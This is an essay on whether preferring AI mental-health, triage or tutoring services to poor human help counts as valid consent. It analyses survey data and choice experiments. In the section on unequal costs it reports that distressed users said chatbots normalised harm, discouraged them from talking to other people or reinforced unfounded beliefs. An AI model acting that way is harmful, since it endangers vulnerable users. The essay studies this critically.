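# When preferring AI to poor human help is not valid consent

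## What is being claimed when people are said to have chosen AI?

AI systems now talk with users about depression, sort patients by urgency (triage) and tutor schoolchildren, work that people used to take to therapists, clinic staff and teachers. Many users turn to these systems because the human help they can get is slow, expensive or bad, or because they can get none. The companies, clinics and schools that supply the systems often justify doing so by saying that these users prefer the AI and that nobody forced them. Whether this justification works depends on whether such a preference is valid consent, meaning agreement that makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong the person who agrees.

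### The access argument in 1966

The justification is about as old as the chatbot. Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966), in *A computer method of psychotherapy*, announced a program that could conduct a therapeutic dialogue with a patient. Ranisch and Meier (2026), in *The Potential Harms of AI Psychotherapy*, revisit that paper and the quarrel that followed. They quote its forecast that computer systems might treat "several hundred patients an hour", and its view that the project would be worthwhile if communicating with such a device could benefit a person with a mental disorder. The forecast is about scale. The plainest statement about scarcity they quote is from 1976, when Kenneth Colby, the Stanford psychiatrist among the three, wrote that the need for mental health care "will always outstrip the manpower".

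Colby probably had the thought earlier. He had worked at a large state mental hospital, according to the 99% Invisible podcast episode *The ELIZA Effect*. In *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, McCorduck (2020) recalls his reasoning from 1965, when she was an assistant at Stanford. Patients in state hospitals might see a therapist once a month if they were lucky, he reasoned, while a program would be there whenever they wanted it, so whatever its drawbacks it was surely better than no help. McCorduck wrote this half a century later, so it is weak evidence for Colby's exact words, though it fits what he published in 1976. The 1966 paper also included the reassurance that the human therapist "would not be replaced", which later versions of the argument sometimes omit. The phrase appears in *Can A.I. Treat Mental Illness?*, a 2023 *New Yorker* article reposted by eMHIC, a digital mental health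 network.

Colby's chief opponent was Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist whose program ELIZA, also from 1966, imitated a therapist by turning users' statements back into questions. Weizenbaum thought machine therapy immoral even if it worked. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders and asked what harm it does to the patient. He feared that computer therapy would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects. Colby called this stance "pseudo-moralizing" and replied that forgoing the technology would be the immoral course.

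In Ranisch and Meier's account, Colby based his case on outcomes and Weizenbaum based his on what therapy is. Neither relied on what patients agreed to. Defenders of today's services often add that users chose them. This changes the argument, because a deployer (whoever offers the AI service to people) can then appear excused from showing that the service helps.

### The better-than-nothing argument

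With the appeal to choice included, the argument has four premises:

1. The human alternative is poor: slow, costly, bad or absent.
2. People prefer the AI service to that alternative.
3. Whoever prefers the AI service and accepts it consents to it.
4. Consent makes the deployment legitimate, meaning that the deployer is morally entitled to carry it out.

If all four claims are true, the deployment is legitimate, so a critic has to say which one is false. Testing the claim about poor alternatives partly means counting how many people choose AI because human help is out of reach. Testing the claim about preference requires studies that vary the options, to find out whether the same people would choose AI if the human option were better.

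Whether acceptance counts as consent is a philosophical question. It depends on whether a choice is involuntary when there is no good alternative, and whether an offer can be coercive even if it only adds an option. Inferring legitimacy from consent requires the most assumptions. The inference can fail because of who made the human help poor, because the service is no better than no help (or no help is the wrong comparison), or because the deployer exploits users even though they agree and benefit. It can also fail because human help gets worse for everyone else, or because the law requires more than agreement.

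The worse a clinic is, the more reasonable it is to prefer a chatbot to it. But poor alternatives are also the usual reason for doubting that a choice is free. So deployers and critics cite the same long waits and high prices, deployers to show that people want their service and critics to show that people had little choice.

### What consent does

Consent changes what one person may do to another. Operating on an unwilling patient is assault, but the same operation is treatment if she agrees to it. Philosophers often describe this as waiving a claim. The patient has a claim against being cut, and she gives it up for a particular surgeon and operation. Her agreement does not make the operation a good idea, and because she can waive only her own claims, it does not permit the surgeon to operate on anyone else.

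A chatbot user's consent is needed to record her intimate disclosures, to expose her to advice that may be wrong and, where somebody already owes her a human therapist, to supply a program instead. Merely putting a program on the market and letting adults try it wrongs nobody.

Consent has this power only when it is valid, and the usual account in medical ethics sets three conditions for validity. The person must have the capacity to understand and make the decision, which a small child or someone in acute psychosis may lack. She must have adequate information about what she is agreeing to. She must also agree voluntarily, which rules out force and threats and, on some theories, much more.

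In *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023) show how the information condition can fail while the user is happy. They invent a patient, Jane, who has depression and anxiety, spends about two hours a week travelling to therapy and then loses her job. Her therapist offers a chatbot for $10 a month that will track Jane's moods, deliver exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (a structured treatment that works on patterns of thought) and send the therapist weekly reports. Jane and the therapist will meet only as needed. Jane is elated and agrees. After a month she is much better, but then the stress of a new job brings signs of depression and thoughts of suicide. The chatbot offers exercises, reading and hotline numbers, and alerts the therapist, who calls. Jane tells her that she had expected proper care from the chatbot and did not get it.

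Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon call Jane's mistake a therapeutic misconception. In research ethics, the term describes trial participants who mistake the experiment for treatment designed around their own needs. Ethicists have argued that such people cannot give fully informed consent. If that carries over, Jane's agreement was defective from the start, even while she was getting better. Jane is fictional, so her story doesn't show how common the mistake is, but real marketing could produce it. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon found that the makers of Woebot, a mental health chatbot, warned on its website that it should not replace clinical care but also stressed that traditional care is not always available when people need it.

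A person can lack both the capacity and the information needed to consent. Dutta Roy (2026), in *We Need Political Philosophy for Mental Health Chatbots*, observes that a 14-year-old who clicks through an app's terms of service has met the procedural requirements of consent but none of the substantive ones.

### Preference, uptake and legitimacy

A preference ranks one option above another. Someone who prefers a chatbot to a six-month wait has not said how either compares with seeing a good therapist next week, and she has not yet given anyone permission to do anything. People can also have the same preference for different reasons. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 articles on chatbots in the role of therapist. Proponents name access as a main benefit, but some authors also expect people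 to prefer a chatbot because they fear stigma and find it easier to open up to a machine. Someone with those reasons might want the chatbot even if an excellent therapist were available nearby, yet her preference looks the same in the data as that of someone who has run out of options.

Uptake measures how many people use a service, whatever their reasons. If a clinic closes its telephone line and routes every patient through an automated system, uptake will be 100 per cent whether or not the patients wanted the change.

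Legitimacy is broader than any of these because it also concerns people who never used the service and duties the deployer already had. User satisfaction does not establish it either. Dutta Roy cites a 2025 survey in which 92.7 per cent of young users found AI mental health advice helpful, and argues, following the political theorist Danielle Allen, that such a figure does not prove a product is just when users had no part in shaping it. Few consumer products would meet a general requirement that users help shape them. Even without that requirement, satisfaction is not enough, since a user can find advice helpful and still have no say in what happens to her transcripts, or no idea what happens to them.

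Consent has received modest attention in the literature. Autonomy, the theme closest to consent, came up in 12 of the 101 articles that Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues reviewed, while privacy and confidentiality came up in 62.

### Three cases and three deployers

Three invented cases help to keep these ideas apart.

An adult with depression joins a six-month waiting list for therapy and talks to a chatbot on her phone while she waits. She found the app herself, can delete it at any time and keeps her place in the queue. She has clearly chosen to use it, but she may not know enough about it, and her decision may not be free if the alternative is six months without help.

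A patient can reach his clinic only through an automated triage system, which uses the symptoms he reports to determine how soon a clinician will see him. He uses it every time he is ill. The clinic never offered him a choice between the system and a receptionist, so his use shows only that he prefers the system to going without a doctor.

A school cannot fill a teaching post and gives the class an AI tutor. The pupils are children, the law requires them to be in school, and the school made the decision. If anybody consents on their behalf, it is their parents, who may have heard about the tutor after it arrived.

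Much also depends on who supplies the AI. Suppose the adult's chatbot comes from a company with no previous relationship with her. The company owes her honesty, reasonable safety and care with her data, but it never owed her a therapist, and offering the chatbot took nothing from her.

Suppose instead that the health service running the waiting list supplies the chatbot, and that the law requires it to treat her. The service is then a duty-holder, a deployer that already owes her an adequate human service, and it is failing to provide one. By accepting the chatbot, she may permit the service to supply it, but she does not obviously release the service from its duty to treat her, just as a creditor who accepts part payment does not thereby forgive the rest of the debt.

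Now suppose that the health service dismissed its counsellors last year and presents the chatbot as an improvement on the queue. The service itself created the poor alternative that makes its offer look attractive. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues report that some authors already fear the constant availability of chatbots could justify removing existing services.

Real deployers can fall between these types. Jane's therapist had professional duties to her but no duty to treat her for free. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon note that a therapist in that position could also take on more patients and earn more.

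### Why the choice deserves respect

The best defence of the better-than-nothing argument begins with the adult on the waiting list. She knows how bad her nights are, what she can afford, what she has already tried and whether she could face telling a stranger about it. A regulator or an ethicist knows none of this, so if she judges that the chatbot gets her through the week, she has better grounds for that judgment than anyone who would make it for her. Taking the chatbot away would not bring the therapist any sooner, and she would have to get through the same six months with less help.

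Colby answered Weizenbaum with a similar argument. Weizenbaum held that humans should listen to the troubles of other humans. According to McCorduck, Colby replied that this was exactly his point, because no humans were available to listen. *Against What Standard?* (Abu Ghanem and Greenbaum, 2026) argues that regulators should compare AI tools with what people can actually get, including waiting lists and no treatment, since many people never receive the ideal human therapy that critics have in mind. If poor options cancelled consent, it would also be disrespectful to the people with the worst options, who would lose the power to give permission and have others decide for them.

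This defence is strongest for a competent adult dealing with a company that owes her nothing. Even then, she knows her own life but not how often the chatbot fails or what the company does with her transcripts, so the case for deferring to her is only as good as what the company has told her. The triage patient also knows his own situation, but nobody asked him. The pupil may not know what a good teacher would have given her. The claim that refusing the AI leaves a person with less assumes that her options are fixed, which is reasonable when the deployer did not help determine them but much less so when it closed the human service itself.

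## How many people choose AI because human help is out of reach?

The better-than-nothing argument assumes that people turn to AI because human help is slow, costly, bad or absent. Researchers can roughly test this by surveying users about their reasons and sorting the answers. Access reasons include being unable to pay, being unable to get an appointment soon enough, and living too far away. An affordable and prompt human service nearby would remove them. But people may still want privacy, fear judgment or not want to burden anyone even when a good therapist is available next week.

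Some answers about why people choose AI are hard to classify. A person who wants advice at two in the morning has no human to ask at that hour, but even an excellent clinic might not reply within seconds. A person whose last doctor dismissed her did reach a human, but the help was bad. Lack of access to human help can look like a strong or weak explanation depending on how one counts such answers.

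### Advice about health

KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, polled 1,343 American adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. In the past year, 29 per cent had used AI for information or advice about their physical health, 16 per cent about their mental health, and 32 per cent about at least one of the two. In a later KFF poll, 29 per cent said they consulted chatbots about health at least once a month, so regular use is probably growing. *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (West Health, 2026) reports a survey of 5,660 American adults, conducted with Gallup from 27 October to 22 December 2025, in which one in four had used AI for health information or advice.

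KFF and West Health both asked users why they used AI. KFF listed possible reasons and asked whether each was a major or a minor one. West Health asked people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days to answer yes or no to twelve reasons. A "major reason" is a stricter test than a "yes", so the two columns below are not directly comparable.

| Reason for using AI for health advice | KFF, "major reason" | West Health, "yes" |
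|---|---|---|
| Could not afford a provider | 19% | 14% |
| Had no provider, or could not get to one | 18% | 16% |
| Did not want to pay for a visit | not asked | 27% |
| Had no time to make an appointment | not asked | 21% |
| Wanted quick answers | 65% | 71% |
| Wanted help outside business hours | not asked | 42% |
| Felt dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past | not asked | 21% |
| More comfortable asking privately (KFF); too embarrassed to talk to a person (West Health) | 36% | 18% |
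| Wanted to look things up before seeing a provider | 41% | 59% |
| Curious about what AI would say | not asked | 67% |

The top two reasons are most clearly about access. KFF does not report how many people gave both, so the share of users with at least one of them as a major reason could be anywhere from 19 to 37 per cent, or 6 to 12 per cent of all American adults. West Health listed "unable to pay" and "did not want to pay" as separate answers. About twice as many people gave the second, and some of them could have seen a doctor but did not think it was worth the price.

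The shares differ widely by income and age. In the West Health survey, 32 per cent of users earning less than $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, against 2 per cent of those earning $180,000 or more. KFF found that 32 per cent of users with household incomes below $40,000 cited cost as a major reason. Among users under 30, 38 per cent named the lack of a regular provider or an appointment, compared with 6 per cent of users aged 50 and over. Lack of access therefore often explains why poor or young users turn to AI, but almost never why well-paid users do.

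Most of these people had human care as well as a chatbot. In the West Health survey, 84 per cent of recent users still saw a provider, and more than half used AI to read up after an appointment. But 14 per cent had skipped a visit because of the AI's answers. Such self-triage seems to be common, since KFF found that 16 per cent of all adults had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to see a doctor. Of the people who had asked AI about a physical problem, 58 per cent later consulted a doctor or other provider. Follow-up was less common among those who had asked about their mental health, of whom 42 per cent later consulted a mental health professional.

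### Who asks chatbots about mental health

If people use AI because they cannot get care, use should be highest among those without care. Some evidence supports this. KFF found that 30 per cent of uninsured adults had asked AI about their mental health, compared with 14 per cent of insured adults. The gap may partly reflect age, because young adults use AI more and are more often uninsured. Insurance made no difference for physical health, where the same explanation should apply.

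Evidence about young people seems at first to point the other way. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, conducted through a panel run by the research institute RAND. In the survey, 19.2 per cent said they had at some point sought a chatbot's advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The share was higher, at 27.7 per cent, among those who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months. After adjustment for age, sex, race and place, their odds of having used a chatbot this way were 1.9 times those of the others. A year earlier, using slightly different wording, the team had found that 13.1 per cent sought such advice. That result appeared in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (2025),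 apparently the source of the satisfaction figure that Dutta Roy criticises.

This does not refute the access explanation. Young people who talk to a physician about their mental health are probably more distressed than those who do not, and distress would also make them more likely to use a chatbot. McBain and colleagues did not measure distress, so they could not compare equally distressed people with and without care. Their figures also imply that about seven in ten of the young users had not talked to a physician in that period, though nobody asked them whether they had wanted to.

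There is less evidence about distance than about any other access reason. None of the American polls offered it as an answer. McBain and colleagues compared young people inside and outside metropolitan areas and found no significant difference in use, but only 133 of their respondents lived outside one. The odds of use outside metropolitan areas could plausibly be anywhere from about half to about double the odds inside them.

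*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of first-time patients at a university psychotherapy clinic in Essen, Germany. Between October 2025 and March 2026, patients were asked whether they had ever consulted an AI chatbot about mental health. Of the 812 who answered and had a diagnosis, 245 (30.1 per cent) had. But the question covered lifetime use, so a patient who talked to ChatGPT while waiting for that first appointment counts the same as one who did so the evening after it.

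Figures for other countries are less reliable. A policy brief, *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, collects estimates that put use at 37 per cent of adults in the United Kingdom, 28 per cent of an Australian community sample and nearly half of young respondents to a survey on a Chinese social platform. It links British use to long waits and Chinese use to the price of therapy. According to the brief, however, robust epidemiological data do not exist yet. Long waits in a country also do not show why a particular user chose AI.

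AI companies hold records of actual use, which don't depend on users' memories. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025, of which 1.9 per cent concerned relationships and personal reflection. But Diel and colleagues cite OpenAI data in which more than a million ChatGPT users show signs of severe mental distress. Such records cannot show whether a user had a therapist or had tried to find one.

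### Not wanting to be a burden

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on why people turn to AI. The researchers gathered 3.3 million posts from 33 Reddit communities and used software to pick out about 2,000 that seemed to mention both AI use and severe distress. They read 230 posts closely to build a list of circumstances, reasons and complaints. Agreement between coders was low to fair, so they treat the list as a way to organise the material and not as a reliable classification. They then used the list to create a survey of 202 American adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

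To qualify, participants had to have used a chatbot for emotional or mental health support in the past 12 months. They also had to report at least one serious problem in the same period: a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide, self-harm, emergency or inpatient psychiatric care, or symptoms or treatment of a professionally diagnosed condition.

Participants then answered the question "Which of the following are reasons you have used AI for emotional support?" and could choose more than one reason. The most common was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62.4 per cent), followed by fear of judgment or misunderstanding (53.0 per cent). Far fewer chose the two reasons about access, which were that they had wanted professional support but could not afford it (30.7 per cent) or could not get it soon enough (29.2 per cent). Another 27.7 per cent had thought their concern was not serious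 enough for a professional, and 21.3 per cent were afraid of what might happen if they told one. One participant feared that being admitted to hospital would leave nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease.

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked for the single most important reason, and 49.0 per cent gave an interpersonal one, 18.8 per cent cited access to professional care, and 5.9 per cent cited distrust or fear of the system. They infer that AI may fill "a disclosure gap rather than only an access gap".

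The 49 per cent figure needs careful interpretation for two reasons. The interpersonal group contained four of the available answers and the access group only two, an imbalance that Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge. Also, two of the four interpersonal answers were "no one I trusted was available in that moment" and "I had no one I trusted to talk to". These describe people who lack human help, just as people who cannot pay a therapist do. Varadarajan and colleagues group them with burden and judgment because all four concern personal relationships, which suits their question. But to find out who would still prefer AI if they had good human help, one would have to move these two answers to the access group.

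Even the answer about burden is unclear. People may mostly mean that they don't want to burden friends and family, in which case a therapist, who is paid to listen, could remove that worry. But 49.0 per cent of the sample were in therapy at the time, and burden was still the most common answer. A weekly session leaves many hours when the only people around are those a person would rather not worry.

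### Similar benefits, unequal costs

In the same survey, 74.8 per cent of participants found their conversations helpful or relieving often or very often, and only 3.0 per cent found them harmful that often. Varadarajan and colleagues compared the 51.5 per cent who had had suicidal thoughts or wished to be dead in the past year with the rest, and found no statistically significant difference on any measure of benefit.

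The group with suicidal ideation reported more harm-facilitating behaviour by the AI than the other group, a moderate difference of 0.57 standard deviations. Varadarajan and colleagues define this behaviour as normalising something harmful, discouraging the user from talking to other people, or reinforcing an unfounded belief. The group with suicidal ideation also reported more reliance on the AI (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more harmful or destabilising experiences (by 0.42). Across the whole sample, 54.0 per cent had encountered at least one harm-facilitating behaviour, compared with 90.5 per cent of the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year.

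These findings rely on people's memory of a year's conversations, and a single survey cannot show whether the AI made anyone worse or whether people in greater distress have different conversations with it. The pattern still matters for consent because a person at higher risk can be as satisfied with the service as anyone else, so neither she nor the deployer can tell from her satisfaction that she is bearing more of the harm.

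Participants also ranked six ways an AI might respond to someone who mentions thoughts of suicide. They were divided on connecting the person to a human at once, which 21.8 per cent ranked first and 24.8 per cent ranked last. People with no recent suicidal ideation strongly preferred crisis resources or a handover to a human over continued conversation, but this preference almost vanished among those with two or more signs of risk. Some people in the latter group apparently came to the chatbot to avoid a human who is available immediately, which is hard to explain by lack of access.

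### Who is missing from the sample

In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey of people who use AI for support, 71.3 per cent of participants were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, but the way they were recruited makes it unsafe to conclude that most such users already have care. One way to qualify was to have symptoms of a condition that a professional had diagnosed, and 94.6 per cent of participants had received a diagnosis at some point in their lives. People who had never managed to see a clinician could qualify only through the questions on suicidal thoughts, self-harm or emergency care, so a person with untreated depression and none of those was excluded.

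Only 15.3 per cent, about 31 people, had gone without professional care all year. The survey also excluded people who had not used AI recently, so it missed those who could not get care and found no alternative, and those who tried a chatbot once two years ago and gave up. Participants needed internet access to join Prolific and fluent English to take part in this study. Varadarajan and colleagues say that their results do not establish how common any of this is.

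"In care" is also generous. About 22 per cent of the sample were on medication but not in therapy, and a person whose family doctor prescribes antidepressants may still be months from seeing a therapist. This would explain how nearly a third of the sample could tick unaffordable care as a reason when most were in care.

The participants who best fit the better-than-nothing argument were the 16.3 per cent, about 33 people, whose only mental health support was AI. Seven in ten of them had had suicidal ideation in the past year. Deployers most need to know about this group, but it is too small to analyse separately.

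### What the list of answers decides

A British survey produced almost the opposite ranking. Slingshot AI, an American company, withdrew its emotional support app Ash from the United Kingdom in January 2026 because of regulatory uncertainty. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey emailed to 7,415 former users, of whom 393 replied. Since losing the app, 27.1 per cent had relied mainly on general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and 26 per cent had sought no support. Only 8.1 per cent had relied mainly on a private therapist and 4.9 per cent on the National Health Service (NHS).

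The 157 people who had turned to general-purpose AI could choose up to three reasons. The most common was instant access, chosen by 78.3 per cent, followed by low or no cost, at 73.9 per cent. A third found it easier than the NHS or other human support, 19.1 per cent cited privacy, and 18.5 per cent thought it more helpful than the alternatives. Stamatis and colleagues call this constrained choice rather than preference.

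Their list, however, did not include an answer about judgment or burden. The list that Varadarajan and colleagues used did not include one about speed or about the AI being free. Respondents could choose only from the reasons listed, so neither ranking shows how the two kinds of reason compare. The British survey also had a response rate of only 5.3 per cent, and those who replied had used Ash far more than those who did not. Four of its five authors came from Slingshot, the company that made Ash, which has an interest in showing that its users lacked good alternatives.

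Between October 2025 and March 2026, Bernaerts and colleagues asked 73 Belgian psychology students why they had used chatbots for mental health support, offering answers about both access and preference. The most common reason was constant availability (63 per cent), followed by finding it easier to talk to a chatbot than to a real person (46.6 per cent) and anonymity (32.9 per cent). Only 19.2 per cent mentioned that it was free or cheaper than professional help. This survey has the best-balanced list of reasons, but its sample is very narrow because all the respondents came from one course at one university and more than half were or had been in treatment.

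Availability may not belong with the access reasons, because a human who is always there might not satisfy everyone who gives it as a reason. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), by Leah Ajmani and colleagues, reports a survey of people who had used AI in a mental health crisis. Respondents found a chatbot easier to reach, even though crisis lines with human staff answer texts around the clock. Perhaps they did not know about the lines. But 26 per cent also said they had not wanted to burden another human, and a human who was always available would not remove that worry.

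### Shame, price and how much people use it

Two further studies examine what goes along with a liking for AI support, without relying on a list of reasons. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of Ash before the British withdrawal. Of the 1,261 who completed the survey, 395 wrote something about human therapy that the researchers could classify. Cost or insurance came up in 24.3 per cent of these answers, shame or stigma in 18.8 per cent ("Guys should have it together", wrote one respondent), and access, such as waiting lists or full calendars, in 17.5 per cent.

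Users who mentioned shame rated Ash 0.45 points more helpful on a five-point scale than those who did not, and users who mentioned access rated it 0.31 points higher. Mentioning cost made no detectable difference. The effect of shame appeared only in people who had already been in therapy. These people had been able to get human help, and two thirds of the 258 who compared it with Ash rated Ash more helpful.

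In the usage records, people who mentioned access barriers had 64 per cent more sessions with Ash, and people who mentioned cost had 70 per cent more. People who mentioned shame had slightly fewer, though that difference could be chance. So the people who liked the app best were not the people who used it most, and a deployer who counts sessions would conclude that poor access plays a larger role than a deployer who reads the ratings would. The coding probably also misses some access problems. People who had never seen a professional were asked why not, but those who had were only invited to share other thoughts about the experience, so someone who had run out of money had no particular reason to mention it. Two of the four authors worked for Slingshot, and everybody in the sample was already a user.

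For *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?*, Park, Brown and colleagues (2025) did not limit their survey to AI users. In April and May 2025 they questioned 1,155 students at an American university and 651 adults recruited on Prolific to match the population by age, gender and race. Participants rated twelve possible benefits and drawbacks on a scale from 0 to 100, once for AI and once for human therapists. They then rated how strongly they intended to use each regularly for their mental health. To find which beliefs predicted these intentions, the researchers used a regression that drops predictors which add little. They repeated it on many subsamples and relied only on the beliefs it kept at least 80 per cent of the time.

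Participants thought AI was cheaper and easier to get than a therapist, but these beliefs did not make them more likely to intend to use it, whereas believing that AI can give emotional support did. Among the adults, a one standard deviation increase in that belief was associated with an increase of about 11 points in intention, and doubts about reliability were associated with a decrease of about 4. The belief that therapy is affordable was the strongest predictor of intending to see a therapist in both groups, with an associated increase of about 7 points.

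Park and colleagues conclude that AI must be emotionally credible as well as convenient. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that people choose AI because human help is out of reach. If nearly everyone thinks AI is cheap, that belief can't distinguish people who plan to use it from people who don't, even if many would stop using it if it cost as much as a therapist. People also don't always do what they intend, and someone who wants to see a therapist but can't afford one may report a low intention to use either.

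### How far the access explanation goes

In the United States, between a fifth and a little over a third of people who use AI for health advice give cost or the lack of a provider as a major reason. Among the adults with recent mental health problems, between 31 and 60 per cent ticked at least one of the two answers about professional care, depending on how many ticked both, while fewer than a fifth called access their main reason. The figures are higher for people who are poor, young or uninsured. They rise past half if wanting a quick answer counts as an access reason, but that would mean requiring a good human service to be instant.

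Lack of access to human help explains a substantial minority of the uptake, and explains most of it only if speed is included. A user who has a therapist but prefers a chatbot for some things has an alternative, so the worry that she had no real choice hardly applies to her. But the deployer also cannot justify the service by saying that she would otherwise have had no help. That justification applies mainly to the people whom these surveys reach least well.

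The reasons people give afterwards for choosing AI are also only a guide to what they would do if a good human service became available. Finding that out takes experiments that change the options people have.

### When nobody asked the user

All these surveys count AI use as the user's choice, but KFF points to a case where it may not be. In its poll, 68 per cent of adults had used a search engine to look for health information, and many search engines now place an AI-written summary above the results. Those people may have received medical advice from an AI without choosing to. The 32 per cent figure leaves them out unless they also used a chatbot.

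Other users did not choose AI over human help. Varadarajan and colleagues observe that a person who already uses a general chatbot for everyday tasks can begin to confide in it without ever having looked for a mental health service. Among the Belgian students, 28.8 per cent said they used AI for everything and so for mental health too. A quarter had confided in My AI, a chatbot built into Snapchat. Such a user accepted the terms of a writing aid or a messaging app before she told it about her panic attacks, and she was not comparing it with a therapist when she accepted them.

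Triage by a clinic is a clearer case. The KFF respondents who asked AI whether to see a doctor chose to do so and could ignore the answer. A patient who can reach his clinic only through an automated system has no such freedom. The polls would miss him, because neither KFF nor West Health offered the answer that his clinic had provided no other way in. If he has a doctor, can pay, and is neither embarrassed nor curious, he might tick "wanted quick answers" and be counted among the 65 or 71 per cent who apparently like AI for its speed. To classify him properly, a researcher would have to ask the clinic whether it kept a telephone line, how long callers waited, and what happened to people who refused the system.

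In tutoring, the person who chooses AI may be the pupil, a parent, a school or a ministry. McBain and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 64 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot and 28 per cent used one daily. These figures cover every purpose, and they do not separate pupils who chose a chatbot for help with schoolwork, perhaps because their parents cannot afford a human tutor, from pupils whose teacher told them to use one. If a school or a ministry buys the tutor, the number of users mostly depends on how many pupils are scheduled to use it.

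Some people use AI because an institution chose it for them, and the institution may have done so because human help was lacking. A school that cannot fill a teaching post may use AI for that reason, but its pupils use it because it is the lesson they were given. When a clinic replaces its receptionists with AI to save money, that is also the clinic's reason and not the patients'. Counting these users among people who "turn to AI because human help is out of reach" would treat somebody else's decision as theirs.

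## Would the same people choose AI if the human option were better?

Suppose the adult on the six-month waiting list values seeing a good therapist next week at 10, six months with only the chatbot at 5, and six months with no help at 3. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. When she uses the chatbot, an observer can conclude that she prefers it to no help, but not how she ranks it against the therapist, because nobody offered her the therapist.

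A woman and a man on the same waiting list for therapy both use a chatbot. Each values it at 5 and waiting without help at 3. She would value seeing a therapist next week at more than 5, but he would value it at only 4 because his last therapist belittled him. If the clinic found them both a therapist, she would leave the chatbot and he would keep it. A deployer who says its users prefer AI to therapists is right about him and wrong about her, and it cannot tell from its own data how many users are like each of them.

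Economists infer people's rankings from what they pick and call the result revealed preference. The inference covers only the options a person could actually have taken. Learning how people rank other options requires changing what is on offer, though the change need not be large. Suppose a woman uses AI because her clinic's queue is long, but would choose the clinic if the wait were two months. The clinic could win her back by cutting its queue to two months, without offering appointments next week.

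### Price, waiting time and accuracy

Clinics seldom improve a human service to test whether people would leave the AI one for it, so researchers have mostly relied on surveys called discrete choice experiments. In these, people choose repeatedly between hypothetical services that differ in features such as price, waiting time, accuracy and whether a human or an AI provides them. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature adds to or subtracts from a service's appeal. The sum of these effects shows how people would probably rank services with any combination of the features.

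Jagemann, Stegemann and colleagues (2024), in *Gender differences in preferences for mental health apps in the general population*, surveyed 2,108 German adults in August and September 2023. Each respondent made 20 choices among three treatments and could refuse all three. The treatments varied in provider (a psychotherapist or an AI app), cost to the patient (nothing, €35 or €120 a month) and feedback time (within an hour or within three days). Only about 8 per cent of respondents preferred AI to a therapist as such.

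A high enough price could reverse that ranking. On average, a free AI app scores 39 points among women and 50 among men, while a therapist at €120 a month scores −46 and −55. At €35 a month, the therapist scores 68 and 59. If appeal falls steadily between those two prices, the average man would switch to the free app once therapy cost about €42 a month, and the average woman at about €57. Jagemann and colleagues did not calculate these switching prices, which depend on the accuracy of the averages. Still, most respondents resemble the woman who values a therapist at 10. If the survey had offered only a free app and a therapist at €120, its results would have suggested that the country likes AI therapy.

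Cost carried 55 per cent of the weight in these decisions, the provider 31 per cent and waiting time only 4 per cent. The weight of a feature depends on how widely the researchers vary it, and this survey varied the wait for feedback only between an hour and three days. German patients wait on average 142 days between a first consultation and the start of therapy, so the low weight does not show that they don't mind waiting. In *Caregiver Preferences for AI-Supported Telemedicine in Pediatric Palliative Care*, a 2026 experiment with people who look after seriously ill children, waiting time accounted for about 60 per cent of the decision. Predicted uptake was 97.5 per cent if the service responded within 6 hours, 85.9 per cent within 24 hours and 55.0 per cent within 48 hours. When doctors and nurses supported the service instead of AI, the 97.5 per cent fell only to 97.4 per cent. Nearly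 all of these caregivers would therefore choose a fast AI service over a slow human one, even though almost none of them cared whether the support came from AI or people.

Where people do care whether a human treats them, AI has to be much cheaper for them to choose it. *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Screening* reports a smaller German experiment in which patients chose between a physician and AI at prices from nothing to €40. Whether the provider was a physician or AI mattered most, and a physician who charged €25 still scored higher than a free AI system. In interviews in China for *Using Theory-Based Frameworks to Identify Barriers, Facilitators, Expectations, and Willingness to Pay*, many participants thought that fully automated online consultations should be free or cheap, but accepted paying when a health professional reviewed the advice.

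Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, asked 802 people of screening age to choose between programmes that used AI in different ways. In Australia's free screening programme, two radiologists currently examine each mammogram, and women get their results in about two weeks. On average, respondents would accept AI in place of one radiologist if results came 10 days sooner. They wanted results 21 days sooner if AI sorted the images and specialists saw only those not at very low risk, and 39 days sooner if AI worked alone. Because the current wait is only about two weeks, faster results alone could not make either of the last two arrangements acceptable to them.

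Higher accuracy could make up for some of the loss of human involvement. Pearce and colleagues described accuracy as the share of radiologists the AI outperformed, from 75 to 100 per cent. They estimated that about 14 extra percentage points would make up for losing one human reader. Making up for AI triage would take about 29 points, which is more than the 25-point range they tested. These averages also combine people who disagree. About 40 per cent of the sample cared mainly about accuracy and had no strong view on how the programme used AI, while 42 per cent were strongly against its use. An accuracy gain based on the average would be more than the first group needed and too little to persuade the second.

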